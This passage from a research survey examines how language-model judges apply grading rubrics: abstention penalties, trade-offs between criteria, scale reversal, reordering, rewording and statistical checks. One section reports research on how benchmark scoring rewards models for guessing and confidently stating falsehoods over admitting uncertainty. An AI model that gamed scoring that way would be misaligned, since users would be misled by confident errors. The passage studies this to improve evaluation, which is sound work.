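Five failures do not prove that every possible response would fail, because the five models may share a weakness. The judges were also far from unanimous, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.42. To establish a contradiction, someone has to read the rules together and show that no response can satisfy them all. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) has three language models check each criterion's scoring conditions for consistency, but two criteria can pass that check and still contradict each other.

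### When guessing costs nothing

When a rubric lacks a criterion, responses of different quality can get the same score. In one scenario from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make guns from household items. Some then suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others only refused. The judges rated all the responses as compliant, because the spec was not detailed enough to separate the more helpful refusals from the rest.

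A missing criterion can also reward the worse response. Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average if it answers and none if it abstains. To maximize its score, it should guess even if its chance of being right is only 1%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under such grading abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. They argue that this helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence.

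Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know." In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses from 1 to 10 using a rubric. They suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower there than a fair response that contains made-up facts.

The missing part of the rubric is a penalty for errors. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, the expected score for answering is

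$$p - k(1 - p)$$

This is above zero only when $p > \frac{k}{1+k}$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the developer sets $\frac{k}{1+k} = t$ and solves for the penalty:

$$k = \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) Say a chatbot is 60% sure that a particular blood-pressure tablet is safe to take with ibuprofen. Without a penalty, its expected score for saying so is 0.6 points. With a penalty of 3, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it does better to admit that it isn't sure.

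Other parts of the scoring program can undo the penalty for a wrong answer. Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit, for example, raises negative scores to zero. If a wrong answer has earned no other points, this removes the whole penalty and makes guessing advantageous again.

Kalai and colleagues want the threshold and the penalty stated in the question, because a model needs the penalty to determine when to answer. Models seem able to use such instructions, though imperfectly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But it gave too little weight to its confidence, with a one-point rise offsetting a threshold increase of only about 0.66 points.

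The formula also gives every error the same penalty. Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. A rubric for one application can come closer to the ideal, for example by penalising a wrong dose more heavily than a wrong brand name.

### What judges do with an undecided pair

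Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, a set of simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion, to see how judges handle conflicting criteria. Each response passes or fails each of five criteria (correctness, completeness, format, concision and use of a required word), and a program verifies every result. In one pair, both responses correctly answered whether 66 or 11 is larger, but one was too long and the other left out a required fact. Of the 4,200 pairs, 1,345 are conflicts like this, where each response passes a criterion that the other fails. In 2,566, one response passes every criterion the other passes and at least one more. In the remaining 289, both responses pass the same criteria.

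In the main test, the judges saw only a list stating, for each of five criteria, whether response A was better, response B was better or they were the same. The prompt told them to answer "underdetermined" if the entries conflicted, and prohibited weights, priorities and majority voting. Six open-weight models, all without step-by-step reasoning, were correct on every pair where one response was dominant or the two were level. But they also named a winner in some of the conflicts, from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

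Some of these choices depended on position. GLM-4-9B chose whichever response came first, both before and after Pan and colleagues swapped A and B, for 766 of the conflicts. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed with the same response after the swap, and every one favoured the response that won on more criteria. The judges behaved as if they were counting the criteria each response won, despite an instruction not to. Counting this way gives every criterion equal weight, so a developer could easily mistake it for a neutral reading of the rubric.

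Letting models reason first nearly eliminated the problem. Pan and colleagues gave three models all 243 possible patterns in several formats. The models named a winner in 2 of 9,720 judgements of conflicts with reasoning enabled, compared with 2,075 (21%) with reasoning disabled.

Language-model judges follow a stated rule more reliably than they detect a missing one. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, judged 200 conflicts from the full text of the responses, each in both orders. When the prompt stated the rule for handling trade-offs, it never named a winner. Without that rule, it named one in 176 of the 400 judgements, even though its own criterion scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 cases, or 29.8% of the 400, it named a winner without stating what decided the choice. Here too it seemed to count criteria, choosing a winner in 96% of cases where one response led by four criteria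 to one, but in only 5% where each response led on one.

The prompt contained no rule for making trade-offs, so GPT-6.1-sol was free to make its own. The 29.8% therefore measures undeclared assumptions rather than failure to follow instructions. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, which may explain part of the difference.

With most evaluation prompts, the judge only has to choose the better response overall. When Pan and colleagues used this kind of prompt with the original six models, the models chose a winner in 97% to 100% of the 849 conflicts tested, although a tie was allowed. If a verdict like this becomes a training label, as GPT-4's ratings did in UltraFeedback, the label doesn't show which criterion the judge overrode.

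### Applying the rule to human scores

Even a judge that follows the rule perfectly can produce a verdict that people disagree with. Pan and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also chose an overall winner. In 23 pairs from one sample, all four people agreed on how the responses compared on each criterion, and the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol, with the explicit rule in its prompt, still named a winner in 16 of 45 judgements of these pairs. Three Qwen models did so in 25 of 46, 35 of 46 and 25 of 29. The models were following the rule, but they had scored the criteria differently from the people, and by their own scores one response was dominant.

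Pan and colleagues also applied the dominance rule to the human scores without the language models. When they used a person's own scores, the rule contradicted that person's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 cases, or 0.6%. When they used the average scores of the other three people, it contradicted the preference in 780 of the same cases, or 28.8%. Averaging was not the cause, because using one other person's scores in a similar test on 2,175 cases produced contradictions 29.9% of the time.

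In MultiPref, who scores the criteria matters far more than any fault in the dominance rule. But the 0.6% may make the rule look better than it is, because a person who likes a response overall may also score it higher on every criterion.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected a larger set of human judgements called HUMAINE. They had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two anonymous chatbots at once, then compare them on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust, ethics and safety. The participants also chose an overall winner. Pan and colleagues used 30,425 of these comparisons to see how often a verdict based on a person's four judgements contradicted the same person's overall choice:

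| Pattern across the four criteria | Comparisons | Contradicted the overall choice |
|---|---|---|
| One chatbot dominates | 23,732 | 196 of 22,437 (0.9%) |
| Three criteria against one | 756 | 28 of 723 (3.9%) |
| Two against one, with one level | 2,222 | 263 of 2,002 (13.1%) |

The percentages leave out comparisons with no overall winner, and the last row is the difference between the totals for different rules. Dominance alone decided 78% of all comparisons. To decide the three-against-one cases too, Pan and colleagues required every criterion to carry between 20% and 40% of the weight. The lone criterion then carries at most 40%, and the other three together carry at least 60%. This raised coverage by only 2.5 percentage points. Two-against-one cases remained undecided because one criterion at 40% can offset two at 20% each.

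If a developer used majority voting for everything, the two-against-one cases would make up 8% of its verdicts but 54% of the contradictions. Those cases would be sensible ones to give to human reviewers.

One can also infer a person's priorities from their past choices. In MultiPref, Pan and colleagues took up to four earlier conflicts per person and kept only the weightings that agreed with that person's choices. This decided 110 more comparisons, but 16 of the 106 with a clear overall preference (15%) were decided against that preference. That error rate is about 20 times the rate for dominance alone.

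### Do unstated trade-offs matter?

Leaving a trade-off out of the rubric may do little harm if judges make it as people would. The HUMAINE figures offer some support for this, since the answer that won on more criteria was also people's overall choice in 96% of three-against-one conflicts and 87% of two-against-one conflicts. Judges that count criteria may therefore usually pick the answer people prefer.

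Better weights also bring only modest gains. Yang and colleagues found that, across six benchmarks, scoring with equal weights identified the response people preferred, or the one labelled correct, 58% to 81% of the time. Their weights raised this by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. They chose two of their method's settings separately for each benchmark, so these gains may be slightly inflated. Most of the remaining errors probably come from missing criteria, mistakes by the judge or disputed labels.

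Rankings of whole systems are even more stable. When *FinTrace* gave its judged and calculated metrics equal shares of the score, the new ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.974 with the original, where 1 means an identical order. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) compared equal weights with weights learned from human preferences and found rank correlations of 0.934 and 0.894 in its two test conditions.

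However, first place can depend on the weights even when the rest of a ranking barely changes. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which tests how well models adapt their register to a prompt, found the same four models at the top under every combined scoring rule it tried. The published rule put DeepSeek-V3.2 first, but one of its component metrics, used alone, put Gemma-3-27B first, so the paper does not name a winner. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a ranking, which averages over many questions, but a preference pair records a single comparison, so a wrong trade-off stays in the data.

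Petrova and colleagues found that participants saw no difference in trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, while only 10% had no overall winner. Everyday conversations therefore reveal little about how people weigh safety against other qualities. When safety was the only criterion that went against the majority, people sided with it in 14 of 225 cases (6.2%), compared with 14 of 498 (2.8%) for the other three criteria. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people give safety more weight than a simple vote count would.

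There is also no single set of human priorities for a judge to match. In HUMAINE, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Different priorities could explain these differences, but so could the topics of conversation, which the groups chose themselves.

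MultiPref provides more direct evidence. In seven of the 23 conflicts where all four people agreed about every criterion, some of them still chose opposite overall winners. In four of the seven, they did so despite also agreeing on how large the differences were. This never happened in the 50 pairs without a conflict. No rule based on those criterion scores could have matched everyone, so in such cases a developer has to choose whose priorities to follow. A developer who is content with a majority vote can say so in one sentence of the rubric, so that readers know safety does not take priority.

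## Experiments that change a rubric's wording, order or scale

Even a rubric that settles every trade-off helps only if the judge applies it as written. Researchers test this by editing the rubric while keeping the judge and the responses the same. Scores should stay the same when an edit preserves the rubric's meaning, and verdicts should reverse when an edit reverses it. A judge has to pass both tests, because one that ignored the rubric and failed every response would still pass the first.

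### Turning the scale upside down

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, swapped the numbers on a rating scale and left the descriptions alone, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent" and so on down the scale. They call this scale reversal. To compare the two sets of scores, they convert the reversed ones back:

$$\text{remapped score} = (\text{lowest} + \text{highest}) - \text{reversed score}$$

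Subtracting a score on a reversed 1-to-5 scale from 6 converts it back to the ordinary scale. If a judge would give Response A, the longer reply about ibuprofen, a 4 on the ordinary scale, it should give a 2 on the reversed scale, which converts back to 4. If the judge writes 4 on the reversed scale instead, the converted score is 2, and a good answer is recorded as a poor one.

Some disagreement would occur without any reversal. Kim and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to 0, but judges still did not always repeat their own scores. So the researchers ran the ordinary rubric twice and used the judge's agreement with itself as a baseline:

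$$\text{deficit} = \text{agreement between two ordinary runs} - \text{agreement between ordinary and remapped scores}$$

They tested seven judges on five benchmarks, giving 35 combinations. The deficit was never negative, and in 30 combinations it exceeded 0.02, their tolerance for ordinary noise. It ranged from zero, for gpt-5.4 on questions with a verifiably right answer, to 0.333, for Google's Gemma-4-31B on MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale. Scales with more levels leave more room for disagreement, so the deficits are comparable only within a benchmark. Larger models did not always have smaller deficits. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had larger deficits than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

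The baseline matters a great deal. These are two judges' results on SummEval, a set of news summaries:

| Judge | Agreement, ordinary rubric twice | Agreement, ordinary and reversed | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.043 |

Both judges changed nearly a fifth of their scores, but they differ in a way that the middle column of figures doesn't show. Gemma repeated its scores almost perfectly until the scale changed direction, while gpt-5.4 was inconsistent to begin with. This difference doesn't make gpt-5.4 the better choice, but it does affect the remedy. Averaging several runs would remove much of gpt-5.4's inconsistency, whereas Gemma's scores would still depend on the direction of the scale.

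A scale on which 1 means "excellent" is unusual and might simply make judges less consistent. The experiment had no human raters to show how often people make mistakes with it. Kim and colleagues checked the consistency of gpt-4o-mini on part of SummEval by running both the ordinary and reversed rubrics twice. The judge matched itself 90.2% of the time on the ordinary scale and 86.6% on the reversed one, but only 65.0% across the two, so extra noise explains only a little of the gap. Anyone who repeats the experiment also has to reverse every mention of the scale. For example, the ordinary prompt reserves a 5 for work with hardly any flaws, and leaving that line unchanged would make the rubric contradictory.

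On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency (whether the summary agrees with the article) and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are more stable when they can check a criterion against a text. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because on another benchmark safety was the second most affected capability even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

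In 25 of the 35 combinations, reversing the scale changed the ranking of whole systems no more than rerunning the ordinary rubric did. The exceptions included BiGGen-Bench, where each response has its own rubric and two of the seven judges put a different system first when the scale was reversed.

### Averaging the two directions

One remedy is to score every response on both scales, convert the reversed score back and average the two. Compared with a single ordinary run, this raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark. On benchmarks where one response is known to be better, it raised accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations.

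However, averaging any two runs reduces noise and breaks ties, so it is fairer to compare the mixed-direction average with the average of two runs in the same direction. Kim and colleagues did this for four open-weight judges on all five benchmarks. In none of the 20 cases did mixing directions clearly beat both two ordinary runs and two reversed runs. With Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, a set of response pairs, the mixed average beat two ordinary runs by 2.84 percentage points but two reversed runs by only 0.19. Most of the 2.84-point gain probably came from the reversed scale, which this judge happened to use better on that benchmark.

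Averaging scores across the two scale directions spares the developer an arbitrary choice between them, but it removes the error only if one direction raises scores by as much as the other lowers them. If a response deserves a 3 and gets a 4 on one scale and a 3 on the other after remapping, the average is half a point too high.

### Longer and shorter scales

The range of a scale can matter as well as its direction. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and twelve graduate students rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could give fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the experiment tests the range of numbers more than the number of levels. The average model score agreed best with the average human score on the 0–5 scale, with an intraclass correlation of 0.853, compared with 0.840 on the 0–100 scale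 and 0.805 on the 0–10 scale.

The evidence for a general rule about scales is weak. The 0–5 scale did best on four of the six benchmarks, and each benchmark supplied only 25 items. The 0–100 scale did best for rating how similar two sentences were, and the 0–10 scale did best for rating chatbot answers.

The human scores also changed with the scale. Among the six men, agreement fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while among the six women it stayed at 0.93. The men's agreement with the models also fell more, by 0.088 compared with 0.026 for the women. The poor result for the 0–10 scale may therefore be due as much to a few of the human raters as to the models.

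Li, Zhao and colleagues also compared each model with itself across the three scales, after converting all scores to a range from 0 to 1. For toxic language and moral choices, the scales gave nearly the same results, with average correlations of about 0.95. For chatbot answers the average was 0.740, and models differed widely, with 0.868 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.479 for Mistral-7B. Some of this inconsistency is ordinary randomness, because the models ran at a temperature of 1 and the study did not subtract the variation that occurs when the same scale is used twice. Still, a developer who switches scales halfway through a project can't assume that a judge's 4 out of 5 is equivalent to its 8 out of 10.

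### Changing the order and the labels

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested rubrics that kept each description attached to its score but listed the levels from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. Across four datasets, these edits changed 16% to 28% of GPT-4o's scores and 28% to 46% of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Most changes were small. On BiGGen-Bench, listing the levels from 5 down to 1 changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores, by about 1.2 points each on average.

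These percentages include the judge's inconsistency across repeated runs, which nobody subtracted. Li, Dou and colleagues also used a temperature of 0, but at that setting in Kim and colleagues' experiment, between 2% and 36% of the judges' scores changed when the grading was repeated.

The edits sometimes brought scores closer to human ones and sometimes moved them further away. On BiGGen-Bench, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores rose from 0.567 with the ordinary order to 0.584 with descending order and 0.595 with random order, while random order lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.509 to 0.483. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional formats such as descending order or letter grades, but the gains are small and depend on the judge. Supplying a full-mark reference answer changed 46% of GPT-4o's scores on the same benchmark and brought them closer to human ones. A large change like this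 is not a fault when the edit gives the judge new information.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of position by using ten orderings of a five-level scale, with each level appearing in each place twice. A judge that scored only by the descriptions would choose each place 20% of the time. On SummEval, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 28% of the time, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B chose the five places almost equally often. For five of the six judges, the effect was weakest on a scale with three or five levels, not two or nine.

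On an ordinary list from 1 to 5, a judge that prefers the last place is lenient and one that prefers the first is strict, so the preference matters even though few developers would list levels as 3, 4, 5, 1, 2. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference, but adding a worked example at each end of the scale reduced the preference by about a third.

Xu and colleagues also ranked four responses to each prompt in two ways, first using the average over the ten orderings and then using the ordinary order ten times. The top response differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these differences are probably broken ties, because the ordinary order tends to give whole-number scores and the average does not. That would help explain why the top response still differed on 21% to 38% of prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, which showed almost no position bias.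 But a broken tie affects a preference pair as much as a reversed judgement does.

The order of criteria is a more practical concern, because criteria have no natural order. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, moving a criterion up or down the list significantly changed its average score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The largest shift was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Grading each criterion in a separate call avoids this problem. Where that is impractical, scores can be averaged over several random orders, and Xu and colleagues found that a few orders give most of the benefit. For judges that benefited from averaging over ten orderings of the score levels, the first three orderings gave about two thirds of the improvement and the first five gave 85%.

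### Saying the same thing in other words

Reordering a rubric keeps its meaning, but whether a paraphrase does is a matter of judgment. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, used GPT-4o-mini to grade essays, summaries and other texts with the original rubric, the same wording in reverse order, and a paraphrase. In their example, the paraphrase changes "crystal clear and completely logical" to "distinct clarity and flawless reasoning", and "confusing and impossible to follow" to "incoherent and completely lacks readability." The meanings differ slightly. An essay made of readable sentences can still be confusing, so a careful grader could justify a different score under the paraphrase.

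Hong and colleagues' system, RULERS, has a model turn the rubric into a fixed checklist, reuses that checklist for every text and then adjusts the results using 200 texts that people have scored. When the rubric changed, RULERS tended to show smaller shifts in agreement with human scores than methods that put the rubric straight into the prompt. The differences were smaller for a benchmark with a short, simple rubric. Reusing the checklist prevents the judge from interpreting the rubric afresh each time, but it also preserves any misreading the model made when it wrote the checklist. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a vague rubric can stay vague after this conversion.

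Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, took more care to check that their rewrites were equivalent to the original rubric. Their judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a safety policy, which served as the rubric, and decided whether the agent had behaved safely. Three annotators certified that each rewritten policy matched the original on six points, including its exceptions and the strength of its prohibitions. One kind of rewrite changed the syntax, another replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", and a third gathered the exceptions into a section at the start.

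Weng and colleagues ran each original prompt three times to measure how much each judge's verdicts varied without any rewording. Among four inexpensive judges, rewrites that kept the prompt's meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that baseline, and moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of them. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no changes beyond the baseline.

Judges seem particularly sensitive to a criterion's grammar. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations in four forms each, in both Korean and English. Two forms were a plain statement and a negated sentence with the same meaning. The other two stated a conditional requirement, one using a condition and the other an equivalent exception. Six inexpensive models gave different verdicts on equivalent forms in 11% to 15% of cases.

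One criterion required the counsellor to end with a summary. The negated Korean version was worded "does not finish the final turn without summarizing." In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, but it reversed the criterion's meaning and marked it as violated. A developer who checked only whether the explanation was accurate would miss this error.

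Consistency varied widely between models. On short test conversations with Korean criteria, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave inconsistent verdicts in 3.8% of cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 24.3%. Some of GPT-5.4 nano's inconsistency is random, because it was also the least consistent model when it repeated the same request. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model that reasoned before answering, never exceeded 3.5%, but it left many answers unfinished. Claude wrote all the materials, which may have given the Claude judges an advantage. Nobody reviewed the materials before the experiment, so some "equivalent" forms may not have been exactly equivalent.

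Han and Kim recommend stating requirements affirmatively where possible. On the test conversations, judges from different companies agreed with a kappa of 0.89 on affirmative English criteria and 0.78 on negated ones. In Korean, the figures were 0.83 and 0.51. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls as things to avoid, such as "Avoids recommending more than 1,200 mg", instead of using negative weights. This may replace the confusion caused by negative weights with confusion caused by negated wording.

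### Reversing the response or the criterion

For the second test, the right verdict has to change. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, first reversed the response. They took 500 HealthBench conversations with one criterion each and had a small model, Mistral-7B, write one response that met the criterion and one that violated it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged both. These are the results for the 493 usable pairs:

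| Response written to meet the criterion | Response written to violate it | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judged met | Judged unmet | 186 (37.7%) |
| Judged met | Judged met | 107 (21.7%) |
| Judged unmet | Judged unmet | 112 (22.7%) |
| Judged unmet | Judged met | 88 (17.8%) |

Only the first row is correct. In the last row, the verdict changed in the wrong direction. (The paper gives 39.6% as the share of unchanged verdicts, but the two middle rows add up to 44.4%.) Counted individually, 591 of the 986 verdicts (60%) were as intended, where chance would give 50%.

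Some of the judge's apparent errors may be errors in the responses it graded. One criterion that Bagaria and colleagues use as an illustration requires an accurate second-line drug class for high blood pressure and a correct initial dose. A 7-billion-parameter model may get these wrong, so the judge could be right to reject its "good" response. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand but give no error rate for that check.

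They then kept the response and reversed the criterion, again using Mistral-7B to write the new version. The verdict reversed, as it should have, in 16.8% of cases for 1,000 responses from Gemma and in 32.2% for about as many from LLaMA. The judge usually failed by marking both the original criterion and its reversal as unmet, which happened in 82.4% of all cases for Gemma and 64.7% for LLaMA. It marked both as met in only 0.8% and 3.1%.

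Across the two versions, about 91% of Gemma's verdicts were "unmet". A reversal needs one "met" among a case's two verdicts, and only about 9% of verdicts were "met", so the verdict could have reversed in at most about 18% of cases. The 16.8% is close to that ceiling and mainly reflects how often the judge returns "unmet".

A judge can be correct to answer no to both a criterion and its reversed version. The strict negation of "says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" is "does not say that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure", and every response meets exactly one of the two. But a model asked to reverse the criterion might write "says that ibuprofen lowers blood pressure", and a response that never mentions blood pressure meets neither that version nor the original. This happens more often when responses leave more out, which could be one reason for the difference between Gemma and LLaMA.

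Bagaria and colleagues write that their findings are not due to limited model capacity, but they tested only one judge, a small one. The judges in Weng and colleagues' study were far more responsive. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations", 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. Loosening a rule, unlike reversing it, should leave the verdict unchanged in clear-cut cases. But human labels also differed between the strict and lenient standards in half of the main sample, so it would be reasonable for about 50% of verdicts to change.

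In Weng and colleagues' experiments, meaningful changes moved at least 32% of verdicts and meaningless rewrites at most 9.1% beyond the baseline. This suggests that judges react more strongly to meaningful changes, although the paper concludes that the two reactions are comparable. It also reports that even for GPT-5.6-sol, 31% of verdict changes were unreasonable, meaning that they came from equivalent rewrites of clear-cut cases. That is a share of the changes, not of all verdicts, so it can be high even when the judge rarely changes its verdict.

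Given these results, a strong judge would probably follow a reversed criterion much better than Qwen2.5-7B does, but this is unproven because neither Weng and colleagues nor Han and Kim tried full reversals. A better experiment would use strict negations, have people check each one and run the judge twice on every version.

### Predicting verdicts from the criterion alone

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of a criterion, without the conversation or the response. For HealthBench, its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the responses. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on met and unmet criteria, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 0.5. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here because, for Gemma's responses, always predicting the more common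 verdict would have been right about 89% of the time, while the classifier was right 82.6% of the time.

Criteria that the judge marked unmet were longer on average and more often contained words such as "not" and "should". The researchers see this as a sign that a criterion's wording can influence the verdict regardless of the response.

But some criteria are harder to meet than others. Almost any reply to the question about headaches will satisfy "mentions ibuprofen", and few will satisfy "explains how ibuprofen affects each type of blood-pressure tablet and gives a safe dose for each." A classifier could learn which criteria are harder and use that to predict even a perfect judge's verdicts. Longer criteria would also be unmet more often, because they usually ask for more.

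Bagaria and colleagues designed the reversal experiments to answer this objection. Each reversal compares a criterion or response with its own opposite, so differences in difficulty between criteria should not matter. This design works only if the reversals are sound and the judge is capable, and both are in doubt here.

Training the same classifier on verdicts from physicians, who have graded some HealthBench responses, would be a more direct check. If their verdicts were just as predictable from the same criteria, difficulty would be enough to explain the result. If the judge's verdicts were much more predictable, that would suggest it relied on the criteria's wording instead of reading the response. Until someone makes that comparison, there is little reason to follow the paper's advice to eliminate predictable criteria, because a benchmark needs some easy criteria and some hard ones.

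### How a judge can fail both tests

The first test makes judges look too sensitive to a rubric's form, and the second makes some of them look insensitive to its content. A judge that sometimes overlooks the word "not" can fail in both ways. If a requirement to summarize before finishing is reworded as "does not finish without summarizing", the judge may read "finishes without summarizing" and change its verdict, although the requirement is the same. If "says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" is reversed by adding "does not", the judge may miss the change and give the same verdict as before.

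Results from reversing a scale are similarly ambiguous. Reversal changes the correct number but not the rubric's meaning. A judge that tends to give a 4 regardless of the score descriptions will still give a 4 after the reversal, and remapping that score to the original scale will make its assessment appear to have changed. The deficits that Kim and colleagues measured may therefore come from judges that are too insensitive to the descriptions, even though the experiment looks like a test of oversensitivity.

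A judge that strongly favours one verdict can also show both failures. Suppose, as a simplification, that a strict judge starts from −3, adds up the evidence and returns "met" if the total is above zero. For one response, the original criterion adds 1 and the reversed criterion subtracts 1. The totals are −2 and −4, so the judge returns "unmet" both times. For another response, the evidence adds 2.9, so the total is −0.1, and a synonym that adds 0.2 changes the verdict to "met".

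In this example, the judge does not respond to a complete reversal but does respond to a synonym, because the first case is far from its dividing line and the second is very close to it. The results of both tests therefore depend on which cases the researchers choose. Rewording will seem more harmful in a sample with many borderline responses, and a judge with a strong leaning will seem less responsive in a sample of responses that give it little evidence.

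## Statistical analyses of criterion scores

Testing a rubric by reversing a scale or rewording a criterion requires grading every response again, but some defects may show up in existing scores if the judge scored each criterion as well as giving an overall verdict. If two criteria almost always receive the same score, they may not measure different things. If the verdict often contradicts the criterion scores, the judge may be relying on something outside the rubric. These analyses use only the judge's scores and verdicts, unlike the classifier that Bagaria and colleagues trained, which predicted verdicts from the wording of criteria.

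### Predicting the verdict from the criteria

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, ran both checks on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests that people had sent to chatbots. For each request, a judge compares a model's response with that of a fixed baseline model, usually GPT-4-0314. In this study, the judges compared the two responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Each comparison had five possible outcomes, from "much better" to "much worse", which the researchers converted to scores from 1 to 5.

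They then looked for the weights that best predicted the verdict from the criterion scores. With $f_{ij}$ for the score on criterion $j$ in comparison $i$, and $o_i$ for the overall verdict, the equation is

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

Say $\beta_0$ is 0 and every weight is 0.2. Criterion scores of 4, 4, 3, 2 and 4 then predict a verdict of 3.4, and if the judge's actual verdict was 3, the error $\epsilon_i$ is −0.4. The share of the variation in verdicts that the criteria explain is

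$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ the average one. Feuer and colleagues call this share schematic adherence. They also fitted a more flexible equation that included squares and products of the criterion scores, to allow for rules such as counting style only when the answer is correct.

| Judge | Explained, simple equation | Explained, flexible equation | Unexplained |
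|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.3% | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.8% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 45.9% | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 36.9–37.6% | 39.4–40.0% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 26.0% | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 6.8–10.1% | 9.5–12.6% | 87.4–90.5% |

The flexible equation explained only two to four percentage points more of the variation than the simple one, so the judges were probably not applying a fixed but more complicated rule. On average, about 55% was unexplained.

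*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, gives a judge prompt with no criterion scores, so these figures don't describe the benchmark as originally published. The judge first writes its own answer to the request. It then considers whether the two responses are helpful, relevant, concise and, where appropriate, creative, and whether any information is missing, before giving a single verdict. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the ranking of 20 models had a rank correlation of 0.93 with a ranking based on human votes.

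Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) introduced the five criteria in *Style Outweighs Substance*, where they rewrote the prompt and told the judge not to write its own answer. They also found that changing the judge's instructions affected the results more than most other changes they tried, so findings about the five-criterion version may not apply to the original prompt.

### What the unexplained share includes

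Some of the unexplained variation may come from judges following their instructions. The 2025 prompt instructed the judge to decide how much each criterion should count "for this particular task and knowledge domain", but the equation uses the same weights for every request. Suppose a judge decides half the requests purely on correctness and the other half purely on style. If the two scores vary equally and are uncorrelated, the equation explains only half the variation, even though every verdict follows from the criteria. Feuer and colleagues define a version with separate weights for each group of similar questions, which would test this, but they report no results from it.

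This matters less when the criteria are more closely related. If correctness and style have a correlation of 0.8, the same judge leaves only 10% unexplained, because a response that wins on one usually wins on the other.

The coarse verdict scale also limits the fit. Even a judge that calculated an exact weighted sum would have to round it to one of the five verdicts, which adds error with a variance of about 1/12. If the verdicts have a standard deviation of one point, this error leaves about 8% of their variance unexplained. If the standard deviation is 0.7, the share is about 17%. The prompt's instruction to choose a tie when in doubt would bunch verdicts in the middle and increase the unexplained share.

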